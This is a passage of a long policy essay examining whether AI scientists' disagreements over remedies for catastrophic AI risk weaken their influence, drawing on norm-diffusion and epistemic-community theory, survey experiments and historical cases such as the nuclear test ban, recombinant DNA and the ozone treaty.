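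| One company stopping alone, and the same company staying in front | Exclude each other | A company that stops soon loses its lead |

In four of the twelve pairs, the two remedies exclude each other. Two of these disputes, over a lasting ban and over Tegmark's tools versus Hinton's caring superintelligence, are about what kind of AI people should end up with. The third is about whether a pause should come before a deal with China. The fourth, over stopping alone, is largely about what should trigger the stop, because Häggström wants a company to stop now and Amodei wants to wait for others. A different selection of pairs would give different totals, so the count is only a rough guide.

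Lifland's response to Amodei's plan for a federal law is a better measure because it compares two real positions point by point. Lifland fully supports three of the plan's five parts: risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He likes the fourth, a waiting period, but wants it to be longer. For the fifth, controlling the pace, he prefers his own cap on research compute. So two people who disagree about whether the country should pause could still support most of the same bill.

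Few of the scientists want to rule out superintelligence permanently. MIRI's draft treaty has conditions for ending the halt, Bengio writes about advancing safely, and Russell would allow a system whose developer had proved it safe. Their long-term disagreement is mostly about how strict the conditions should be and who decides when developers have met them.

They disagree much more about the next few years. Amodei would say that the most capable AI in the world should be more capable a year from now, provided that progress is slower and safeguards are better. Lifland, Häggström, Yudkowsky and Soares would say it should not. Russell's rule would probably forbid it too, because nobody can yet supply the proof he wants. InternetUA reported that he believes humanity has the right to stop a technology that becomes unacceptably dangerous, even after companies have invested trillions of dollars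 in it. A government deciding whether to let the next large training run begin would therefore get conflicting advice from them, even if nearly all of them could accept the same outcome decades from now.

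## What do theory and experiments say about experts who agree on a problem but not on the solution?

A government that gets conflicting advice about the next training run might treat the conflict as a reason to do nothing, or it might treat the danger as settled and pick the remedy it finds easiest to accept. Two theories in political science bear on which is more likely, one about how international norms spread and one about how experts influence governments. Public opinion experiments, mostly about climate change, test a few of the steps in these theories.

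### How a norm spreads

Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) divides the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments, often through an existing organisation such as the United Nations. Governments that adopt the norm early mostly do so for domestic reasons, such as a campaign at home. If enough of them adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and a "cascade" begins, in which other governments adopt it under international pressure even if nobody at home is asking for it. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted, as they now do with women's right to vote.

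Finnemore and Sikkink thought that tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted a norm, which is about 65 of the UN's 193 members. The norm also needs the "critical" states, without which it can't achieve its purpose. For AI these surely include the United States and China. If 65 countries with no frontier AI company banned superintelligence, companies elsewhere could still build it.

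The AI scientists are still in the first stage, and their disagreement makes it hard to say what norm a government would be adopting. Suppose 25 countries prohibit superintelligence, 25 require a licence to build it and 15 write red lines into law. All 65 would have adopted the norm that nobody may build AI that people can't control, and a cascade may be close, but only 25 would have adopted a norm of prohibition. Whether the disagreement delays a cascade therefore depends a good deal on whether governments see these measures as versions of one standard.

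Finnemore and Sikkink also report that clear, specific norms tend to do better than ambiguous ones. That is a problem for the drafters of the joint letters, who won some signatures with deliberately vague wording. That vagueness could also make it harder for governments to tell later who is complying.

The theory generalises from past campaigns and is easier to apply in hindsight. In *Finnemore and Sikkink*, a set of notes on their paper, a scholar accuses the two of tautology because they use the existence of slavery as evidence that people held the belief that supposedly made it possible. Tipping points have a similar problem, since nobody can be sure that a norm has reached one until other governments follow.

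### What gives experts influence

Finnemore and Sikkink's entrepreneurs can be anyone with a cause. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, asked more narrowly why governments sometimes follow experts. He argued that a government may be uncertain what is in its own interest when the result of a policy depends on what other countries do and on technical processes that officials don't understand. It then turns to specialists who can explain those processes and the likely effects of acting. If some of these specialists get posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence lasts, and a government they have persuaded may go on to persuade others.

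Haas called a group that can do this an epistemic community. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things.

| What the members share | Do the warning AI scientists share it? |
|---|---|
| Values that give them a reason to act | Mostly. They all want to prevent a catastrophe, but they weigh lost medical benefits and the power of governments differently |
| Beliefs about cause and effect | About half. They agree on how AI could escape control, but not on what a treaty, pause or licence would achieve |
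| Standards for judging knowledge | Only loosely. They have no agreed test of whether a powerful system is safe |
| A common policy enterprise | In part. They have signed joint calls for oversight, but many of them also work on rival plans |

The second row probably matters most. In Haas's definition, experts also use their shared causal beliefs to work out the links "between possible policy actions and desired outcomes", so agreeing that AI is dangerous isn't enough to meet it. Anna and Tom, the two imaginary scientists in the earlier calculation, gave the same estimate of the danger but had opposite expectations about a ban. Under Haas's definition, their disagreement about what a ban would cause is a difference in causal beliefs, not just in taste.

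He also thought that a shared faith in the scientific method wasn't enough to define such a community, since people who have it can still interpret ambiguous data differently. AI researchers are an example, since the people in Field's survey all had a background in machine learning but disagreed about whether AI would stay controllable. The scientists who warn of catastrophe are much closer to being an epistemic community than AI researchers in general.

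The theory can also be applied by treating these scientists as several small communities. MIRI's researchers share values, a causal theory, a way of arguing and a draft treaty, so they seem to meet all four criteria on their own. Anthropic's safety researchers might too. Governments could then listen to whichever group had placed its people in the right government offices, and the division would affect which group has influence more than whether any group does.

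Even experts who agree may have little influence. Haas accepted that the distribution of power between states limits what experts can achieve. He drew on John Ikenberry's study of the economists who planned the postwar economy, which suggested that experts could agree only in areas removed from "the political whirl". AI is plainly not such an area. The evidence for the theory is also limited. Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most researchers had looked only at groups of scientists, and at single cases. If a united group got its way in one case, we can't infer that a divided group would have failed.

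### Arguing about a rule without weakening it

Research on norm contestation gives a reason to doubt both theories' implication that open disagreement is a handicap. Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann argued in *Things we lost in the fire* (2013) that disputes about how a norm applies leave the norm intact, while disputes about whether it is valid often weaken it over time. For example, two drivers who disagree about whether a speed limit applies to ambulances both accept that there should be speed limits, but a driver who says the government has no business limiting speed does not.

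Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues compared four current and two historical norms in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). The current ones included the ban on torture and the moratorium on commercial whaling. The norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, but stayed robust when challengers disputed only how to apply them, as long as the dispute did not become permanent.

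The closest thing the AI scientists have to a core is the rule "do not build what you cannot control". Most of their disputes are about how to apply it. Russell and Amodei disagree about what a developer must show before release, while Lifland and Amodei disagree about whether to limit computing power or to withhold new models from research. None of the three claims it would be fine to build an AI nobody could control.

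Hinton's plan for a motherly superintelligence is a partial exception, because it would break the rule even if it kept people safe. To include his plan, the core would have to forbid building anything that *endangers* people, a broader rule that an inspector would find much harder to check.

The public seems to accept the core principle that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, 82 percent agreed with it. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, so the true figure may be lower. But the differences between the parties were small, which would be unusual if voters saw the principle as a partisan cause.

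These findings are hard to apply to AI because the six norms already existed when people began to contest them, whereas the AI scientists are arguing before any government has adopted the norms they propose. An argument about ambulances does little harm to an established speed limit, but it might delay the first one for years.

A dispute over how to apply a rule can also turn into one over whether the rule is valid. In the current cases, Zimmermann and colleagues trace that change to whether people saw the international institutions as procedurally fair. *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) compares African objections to the duty to prosecute international crimes with American objections to the torture ban. The African objections grew into a wider attack on international criminal accountability, but the American ones did not spread. The researchers attribute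 the difference to hierarchy, which was much stronger in the arrangements for prosecution. If this finding holds for AI, countries shut out of the two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty might object to the council at first and later reject the rule itself.

### When experts disagree about the facts

The theories are about governments, but most of the experiments are about ordinary people. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans that varied how much scientists were said to agree about an environmental problem. Even a small minority of sceptics made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced support for dealing with it. The effect did not depend on respondents' social or economic position.

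Support was highest among people who received no information about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that people assume scientists agree almost completely unless told otherwise. On that view, enlarging an already large majority of scientists adds little support, because the few remaining sceptics still reduce it.

This is bad news for the scientists who warn of AI catastrophe, because LeCun disputes the danger. It doesn't apply directly to Häggström, who disputes only the remedy. But a headline such as "Experts split over AI" could refer to either disagreement, and a reader who mistakes an argument about remedies for one about the danger may react much as Aklin and Urpelainen's respondents did.

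People are also probably less likely to believe that AI experts are nearly unanimous, because Hinton and LeCun have disagreed in public for years. If so, people would have less confidence to lose.

Even complete agreement among experts might achieve less than campaigners hope. In climate experiments, telling people that nearly all scientists agree clearly changes what they think scientists believe, but has much less effect on which policies they support.

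The nearest equivalent for AI is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which reports two preregistered experiments. Messages about scientific consensus increased support for AI research only indirectly, by raising people's estimates of how far scientists agree, which led to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Those beliefs mattered more among people who doubted that scientists could work together well, while hope mattered more among people who were confident that they could. Public quarrels that make scientists look unable to cooperate might therefore change how a consensus message works. But these experiments were about promoting AI research, and consensus messages could affect support for restricting AI quite differently.

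Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested another worry about mixed messages, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing. They showed some people headlines about catastrophic risks and others headlines about present problems such as discrimination. According to Huber, writing for the university, warnings about the long term did not automatically make people less alert to present problems. So scientists who stress different dangers may not be competing for attention. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test disagreement about solutions.

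### Does it matter which remedy a scientist backs?

John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University varied the remedy that a scientist proposed. They showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. In The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, one of the researchers explains that Wilson stayed credible when he called for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants and lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear plants. The loss was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* (2016), and the researchers thought it was caused by the particular remedy rather than by advocacy itself.

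In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues extended the idea to four topics and 2,453 American adults. Each person read an extract from a newspaper article by Dr Wilson. In one version he only described a danger. In the others he also proposed a law, either mild or more controversial. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about washing hands, and the controversial one was to make yearly flu shots compulsory. People then rated his credibility on an eight-point scale.

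The table shows how the controversial proposals changed his rating, compared with the version with no proposal. The figures come from *Correction* (2019), which fixed errors in the researchers' data.

| Subject of the controversial proposal | Change in credibility | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | −0.38 | Yes |
| Marijuana | −0.17 | No |
| Climate change | −0.01 | No |
| Severe weather | +0.26 | Yes |

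The ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Dr Wilson's credibility by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. For severe weather, proposing limits on building near the coast raised his credibility, even though people recognised that proposal as controversial too. Proposing the mild laws never lowered his credibility, and it raised it for severe weather and climate change.

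Beall and colleagues suggest that compulsory flu shots felt more personal because they would affect everybody, while few people own coastal land. If that is right, a scientist who wants to limit the size of data centres might lose less credibility than one who wants to take away people's chatbots, even if the limit would be drastic for the companies. The experiment can't confirm their explanation, because the proposals differed in many ways.

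Each participant in these two experiments read only one scientist, and nobody argued with him. The experiments can show whether supporting a remedy makes a scientist less credible, but not what happens when five equally distinguished scientists recommend five different remedies.

### Do radicals help moderates?

Amodei might benefit from people such as Yudkowsky making more radical demands, because a waiting period looks modest beside a treaty that allows air strikes on data centres. Scholars of social movements call this a positive radical flank effect. The radicals could also have the opposite effect and make the whole movement look unreasonable.

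Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments in the United States, one on the animal rights movement (1,116 people) and one on the climate movement (1,656 people). Participants first read about one group. The researchers varied its aims and tactics separately. The climate group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches, or damaged property and threw stones at the cars of oil company employees. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group and said how much they supported it.

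| The first group's aims and tactics | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics made the moderates look less extreme by contrast and raised support for them by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.8 in the second. Both increases were small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. Radical aims did not significantly affect support for the moderates in either experiment.

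The AI scientists differ mainly in their aims, so the most relevant comparison is between the two rows with peaceful tactics. Support for the moderates was higher when the other group had radical aims, by 0.22 points and 1.8 points, but differences that small could easily be chance. The experiments therefore give little evidence that Yudkowsky's demands help Amodei, and none that they hurt him.

The radicals themselves got much less support. In the animal rights experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 when it had moderate aims and 2.53 when it wanted people to stop eating animals altogether. People who call for a ban on superintelligence might see a similar drop in support, although banning a technology that doesn't exist yet takes less away from people than banning meat.

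Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour the positive effect, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. No one in the experiments tried to link the groups or set them apart. In real politics, opponents can say that the moderates are extremists in disguise, and the moderates can denounce the radicals, as Amodei did when he complained about calls for "extreme actions". The radicals can also denounce the moderates, but the participants read nothing like Häggström's attack on Amodei's plan.

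### The missing experiment

Most experiments on expert disagreement vary whether the experts agree about the facts, and few vary whether they agree about what to do. To find out whether, and how much, the AI scientists' disagreement weakens them, researchers would have to hold agreement about the danger constant and vary only agreement about remedies.

They could tell every participant that the same five scientists study AI, and assign people at random to one of six versions:

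1. All five warn of a catastrophe and propose nothing.
2. All five warn and propose the same remedy.
3. All five warn, but each proposes a different remedy.
4. The same as version 3, except that they also call one another's remedies useless or dangerous.
5. The same as version 3, except that they all endorse one first step, such as inspectors inside the companies.
6. Three warn of a catastrophe and two say the danger is imaginary.

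Comparing versions 2 and 3 would measure the effect of disagreement over remedies, and version 6 would allow a comparison with the effect of disagreement over facts. The shared remedy in version 2 should vary at random among the remedies in version 3. Otherwise, if the experts all backed licensing, for example, the researchers might mistake its popularity for the benefit of agreement. What happened to Dr Wilson makes this a real danger.

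The researchers should ask participants separately whether AI is dangerous, whether the government should act at all, and which remedy they support. Disagreement among the experts might change only the third answer. The researchers should also ask again after a few weeks, when people may remember that the experts disagreed but not what they disagreed about.

The experiment would need about 800 people for each version, or 4,800 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the size that Simpson and colleagues found (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.14² = 800). Testing officials and legislators' staff would be more informative than testing the public, because Haas had them in mind, but there are far fewer of them. With 100 officials in each version, the researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

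### When division should hurt and when it should help

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the best available guide is what the theories and the partial evidence imply. Much depends on whether supporters of each remedy prefer the other remedies to doing nothing. Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 30 follow the scientists who want a ban, 30 follow those who want pacing, 30 follow those who want licences, and 10 want no action. If the 90 who want action would all accept any remedy over none, each remedy would beat inaction by 90 votes to 10. If each group thinks the other two remedies are worse than nothing, every remedy would lose to inaction by 70 to 30, although 90 members want the government to act.

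Tom is in the second position on a ban, while Lifland's view of Amodei's plan for a federal law is closer to the first. Scientists can therefore do a lot to limit the harm from their disagreement by saying which of their rivals' measures they would accept as second best.

Division should also hurt the experts when the audience can't tell what they disagree about. Opponents of regulation have an incentive to present an argument about remedies as doubt about the danger. The scientists can make this harder by repeating that the danger is real each time they criticise a colleague's plan, though journalists may leave that out.

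Some remedies also work much better than others when experts disagree. Countries can try different licensing and liability rules and copy whatever works, so having several proposals is an advantage when nobody knows which is best. But a worldwide halt requires countries to agree on one text, and it fails if the United States follows the scientists who want to pause first while China waits for a deal. Trial and error is also a poor way to learn about a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

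So when experts propose different remedies, this should do the least harm, and perhaps some good, while governments are still deciding whether AI is their problem. A minister who rejects a treaty may still listen to a proposal for licences. The harm should grow once officials are drafting a particular rule and ask the experts what number to put in it. Campaigners against earlier dangers often had years between these stages, but the AI scientists may have only months if Christiano is right about how soon an AI takeover could happen.

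## What happened when earlier scientists divided over remedies?

Scientists who warned of earlier dangers also disagreed about what to do. Physicists split over nuclear weapons, biologists over genetic engineering, and climate scientists over nuclear power, carbon prices and whether to study dimming the sun. The chemists who warned about the ozone layer had much less to argue about, so their case is a useful comparison. For each case, we can ask what the scientists agreed on, what they disputed, who used the dispute and what rule resulted.

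### Atomic scientists and the first bombs

According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the physicist Niels Bohr warned Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 that the atomic bomb could lead to an arms race. The two leaders rejected his proposal to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, and ordered enquiries to make sure he leaked nothing. The whole subject was secret, so Bohr failed without any public quarrel among physicists.

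In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the Chicago bomb laboratory tried again. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could keep its lead for only a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. The committee suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of other countries. They thought even a demonstration might be a mistake if an agreement looked unlikely, because other countries would start racing to build their own bombs sooner.

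Five days later, four senior physicists who advised the government reported that their colleagues' opinions "are not unanimous", ranging from support for a demonstration to support for military use (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*). The four favoured military use because they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. The Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, agreed with them on 21 June, according to OSTI, the US energy department's technical information office. In July Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, organised a petition that 70 scientists signed, but President Truman didn't see it before the bombs fell.

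The split can't have caused this outcome. On 1 June, ten days before Franck and his colleagues finished their report, the Interim Committee had already recommended an attack without warning. The disagreement may, however, have made officials more comfortable with their decision.

### When the advisers agreed

Atomic scientists sometimes agreed on a remedy and still failed. In early 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, guided a small board of consultants to the US government. Their unanimous findings became the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police national bomb programmes, so they wanted an international authority to own all material that could be used to make a bomb. They accepted that the plan would eventually end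 nearly all of America's advantage.

Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex. The Soviet Union replied with its own plan, and the talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because the two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. More agreement among American physicists probably would not have changed Stalin's mind.

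Three years later the government asked its scientific advisers whether to build the hydrogen bomb, which would be hundreds of times more powerful than the atomic bomb. All eight members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) who attended opposed an all-out effort. Six of them thought the United States should promise never to build it, whatever the Soviet Union did. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. Häggström and Amodei now disagree over much the same question, whether to stop alone or only if others stop too.

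In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The physicist Herbert York later judged, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the committee had been right. Its members disagreed about the form of a pledge, but Truman rejected the part of its advice that they all agreed on. He could also find eminent physicists outside the committee, such as Edward Teller, who wanted the bomb built.

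### The test ban and the argument about cheating

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others signed a manifesto warning that nuclear war might end the human race. They mainly asked governments to settle disputes peacefully. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and let scientists from both sides of the Cold War talk privately.

In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from 9,000 scientists in 43 countries who wanted an end to nuclear tests. Teller and a colleague answered in *Life* magazine that people overrated the risk from fallout, the radioactive dust that tests spread through the atmosphere. In a televised debate that February, Pauling estimated that continued testing would cause genetic disease in 15,000 children a year, while Teller said nobody had proved any harm. *The Pauling-Teller Debate*,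 in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the two men moved from fallout to their values, with Pauling putting peace first and Teller, who had fled the Nazis, putting freedom first.

A more technical dispute, over whether anyone could detect cheating, did more to shape the treaty. That summer, experts from East and West met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Teller argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion to hide it, but Carson Mark, of the Los Alamos laboratory, disagreed.

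New American data then made earthquakes resembling small nuclear tests seem much more common than the experts had thought, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. On those figures, the negotiators would have needed many more inspections to tell earthquakes from tests. The analysts' work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

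Opponents of a ban used such doubts to their advantage. *Containing science*, a dissertation by the historian Paul Rubinson, argues that when scientists gave technical reasons for disarmament, the US government promoted the technical objections of scientists who favoured nuclear weapons. The split also made it easier to discount both sides. In the early 1960s, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* cited Teller and Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, as its classic example of scientific opinion based on political judgement.

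By 1963 the governments were close on the number of inspections. The Americans had first asked for 20 a year, but President Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three. They couldn't agree on a number, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground tests legal. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Teller had asked in 1958 for a partial ban that allowed some underground tests, but he attacked this treaty.

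The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, which was good for public health. A 2001 US government study tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 American cancer deaths. But the treaty made underground tests routine, so the arms race continued.

Disagreement among scientists probably made a complete test ban harder to get, because it gave sceptical senators a respectable reason to demand perfect verification. But a united profession might well have failed to win one too. The US military chiefs had their own reasons for wanting to keep testing, and Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

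### Genetic engineering and a sliding scale of risk

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. The paper admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated.

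Many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That can only be true of open research, because the Soviet Union was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use the same methods. Some Europeans distrusted the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss laboratory director who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans would carry on with the technique while a moratorium kept others from using it.

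About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. They disagreed about how large the risks were, but they found a rule that didn't require them to settle the question. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching the strictness of the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats and a ban on eating. High-risk work needed airlocks, showers and bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The scientists wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those using toxin genes. As evidence came in, regulators could move an experiment up or down the scale.

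The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Because the NIH paid for most of the research, it could enforce them by withholding money. It relaxed the guidelines within a few years, as experience suggested that the dangers were small.

Other scientists wanted much stronger limits. Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at Caltech, thought the guidelines covered only immediate medical hazards and ignored how new organisms might affect evolution. The group Science for the People said the public should take part in the decision. *Time* described biologists as "bitterly divided" (Time's *DOOMSDAY*). In a letter that December, Berg (1976) complained that Sinsheimer was campaigning against the research as too dangerous while seeking money for a laboratory to do it in.

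Local politicians took up the dissenters' arguments. When Harvard planned a containment laboratory, biologists who opposed it invited a city councillor to observe the debate. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, then held public hearings. In the summer of 1976 the city stopped all such work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, which recommended stricter rules than the NIH's. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) counts 90 communities around Boston that had passed their own rules by 2024, and argues that these rules helped the industry grow by giving companies a predictable place to invest.

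Congress never passed a law. Many biologists lobbied against legislation, and the dangers looked smaller every year. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 delegates at a 1977 Gordon Conference wrote to oppose a bill from Senator Edward Kennedy. Scientists at a meeting in the same series had warned of the dangers four years earlier.

Despite the division, the moderates got national guidelines, and the dissenters got stricter rules in some cities. It helped that the moderates asked for precautions most laboratories could afford, and that researchers who disliked the precautions had to follow them to get grants.

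### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that protects life from ultraviolet light. Anyone who accepted this explanation could see the remedy, which was to stop releasing CFCs.

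Scientists still argued about the size of the problem. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 7 percent of ozone would eventually be lost. It raised the estimate to 16.5 percent in 1979 and lowered it to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. Manufacturers cited the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

Governments, meanwhile, disagreed about how to restrict CFCs. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on its factories' production capacity. The factories had spare capacity, so production could have kept growing under the cap. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done. Because of this disagreement, the convention signed in Vienna in 1985 set no limits on CFCs.

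The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, when 24 countries agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but researchers did not announce the measurements that firmly tied it to chlorine until after the signing. Governments later agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

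The agreement among scientists surely helped, but the economics were also very favourable. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion. Even if no other country joined, it estimated, the benefits to the United States would be roughly $1.4 trillion, about 65 times as much, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The country's position was like the last column of the earlier game between two AI companies, in which stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had also said that substitutes could be ready within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

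### Climate

Climate scientists agree on their diagnosis at least as firmly as the ozone chemists did. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called it unequivocal that people have warmed the planet. Nearly all climate scientists also want to cut carbon dioxide emissions, but they disagree about how.

Scientists who agreed on getting rid of fossil fuels have sometimes argued bitterly over what should replace them. In 2013 James Hansen and three other prominent climate scientists wrote an open letter urging environmentalists to support nuclear power. Two years later Mark Jacobson of Stanford published a plan to run the United States entirely on wind, water and sunlight. When 21 researchers argued in a 2017 paper that his plan rested on errors, he sued the lead author and the journal's publisher for $10 million, then dropped the case.

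Economists came much closer to agreeing on a remedy. In 2019 more than 3,500 American economists, including 27 Nobel laureates, called for a carbon tax with the proceeds returned to the public, but the United States still has no national carbon price.

The best-known opponents of climate policy used doubts about climate science more than scientists' disagreements over remedies. A 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute defined victory partly as getting ordinary people to recognise the uncertainties in climate science. Governments disagreed over a separate question, who should pay. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones.

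In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments avoided most of the argument about remedies by agreeing on a temperature goal and letting each country set its own target and choose how to meet it. A country that wants nuclear power and one that wants only wind can both sign. But no country is legally bound to reach its target, and the world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2015.

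This approach can't resolve the dispute over solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by, for example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. In January 2022 Frank Biermann and other scholars proposed an international non-use agreement, under which governments would refuse to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. They argued that nobody could govern it fairly and that the prospect of using it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. A year later more than 60 scientists, including Hansen, signed a letter calling for more research, including small field experiments. Many of them didn't support using the technology, but they thought governments should understand it before an emergency forced a decision.

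These positions are incompatible because one group wants research that includes experiments the other would forbid. At the United Nations Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland proposed a group of experts to examine the subject, while African countries pressed for non-use. The Swiss withdrew their proposal, and the meeting ended without a decision. Without a treaty, anyone willing to act can go first, as an American start-up did in 2022 when it released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico. The Mexican government learned of it afterwards and announced a ban.

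### What else differed

The table separates some of the episodes, because the atomic scientists agreed at some times and not at others.

| Episode | Did experts agree on the remedy? | Cost of complying | Military rivalry | Who had to cooperate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International control of the atom, 1946 | Yes, among the American consultants | Very high: America's monopoly and the Soviet bomb project | Intense | Two superpowers | No agreement |
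| Test ban, 1963 | No | Low, since tests could continue underground | Intense | Three nuclear powers | Partial treaty |
| Genetic engineering, 1976 | Mostly, with strong dissent | Low: short delays and better laboratories | Little in open research | Laboratories that mostly shared one funder | National guidelines and local laws |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Low, with substitutes on the way | None | A few large producers | Binding cuts, then a phase-out |
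| Climate, 2015 | On cutting emissions, but not on how | High, and spread over decades | Indirect | Nearly every country and industry | Targets that countries set themselves |
| Solar geoengineering, 2024 | No, not even on research | Low for now, as nobody depends on it | Possible | Any country able to deploy it | No agreement |

Ease of compliance fits the results at least as well as expert agreement does. Governments accepted firm rules in 1963, 1976 and 1987, when complying was easy, and the experts were united in only one of those years. Geoengineering is an exception, because a ban would be easy to comply with today and governments still haven't agreed on one. The ozone case had nearly everything in its favour at once, so we can't tell from it how much the chemists' agreement contributed.

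Four cases are too few to measure the effect of division, especially when they differ in many other ways and are famous partly because of how they ended. But the test ban and the NIH guidelines were both adopted despite division, so it doesn't always prevent a rule. Oppenheimer's consultants and the 3,500 economists found that agreement isn't enough to produce one. Division may still make rules weaker or later than they would otherwise have been.

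The test ban offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the countries, leaders and rivalry were the same for every kind of test. Governments banned atmospheric tests, which experts largely agreed they could detect, but left underground tests legal after experts disagreed about whether they could detect small ones. The comparison is still imperfect, because underground tests also let the weapons laboratories continue their work.

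## Has disagreement over remedies cost the AI scientists influence?

Opponents of a complete nuclear test ban used a quarrel among physicists to demand more than the treaty's supporters could deliver. If division over remedies has reduced the AI scientists' influence in a similar way, the record from 2023 to December 2026 should show three things: opponents of regulation quoting one worried scientist against another, officials citing the disagreement as a reason to wait, and governments acting soon after the scientists agreed on something but stalling while the scientists disagreed.

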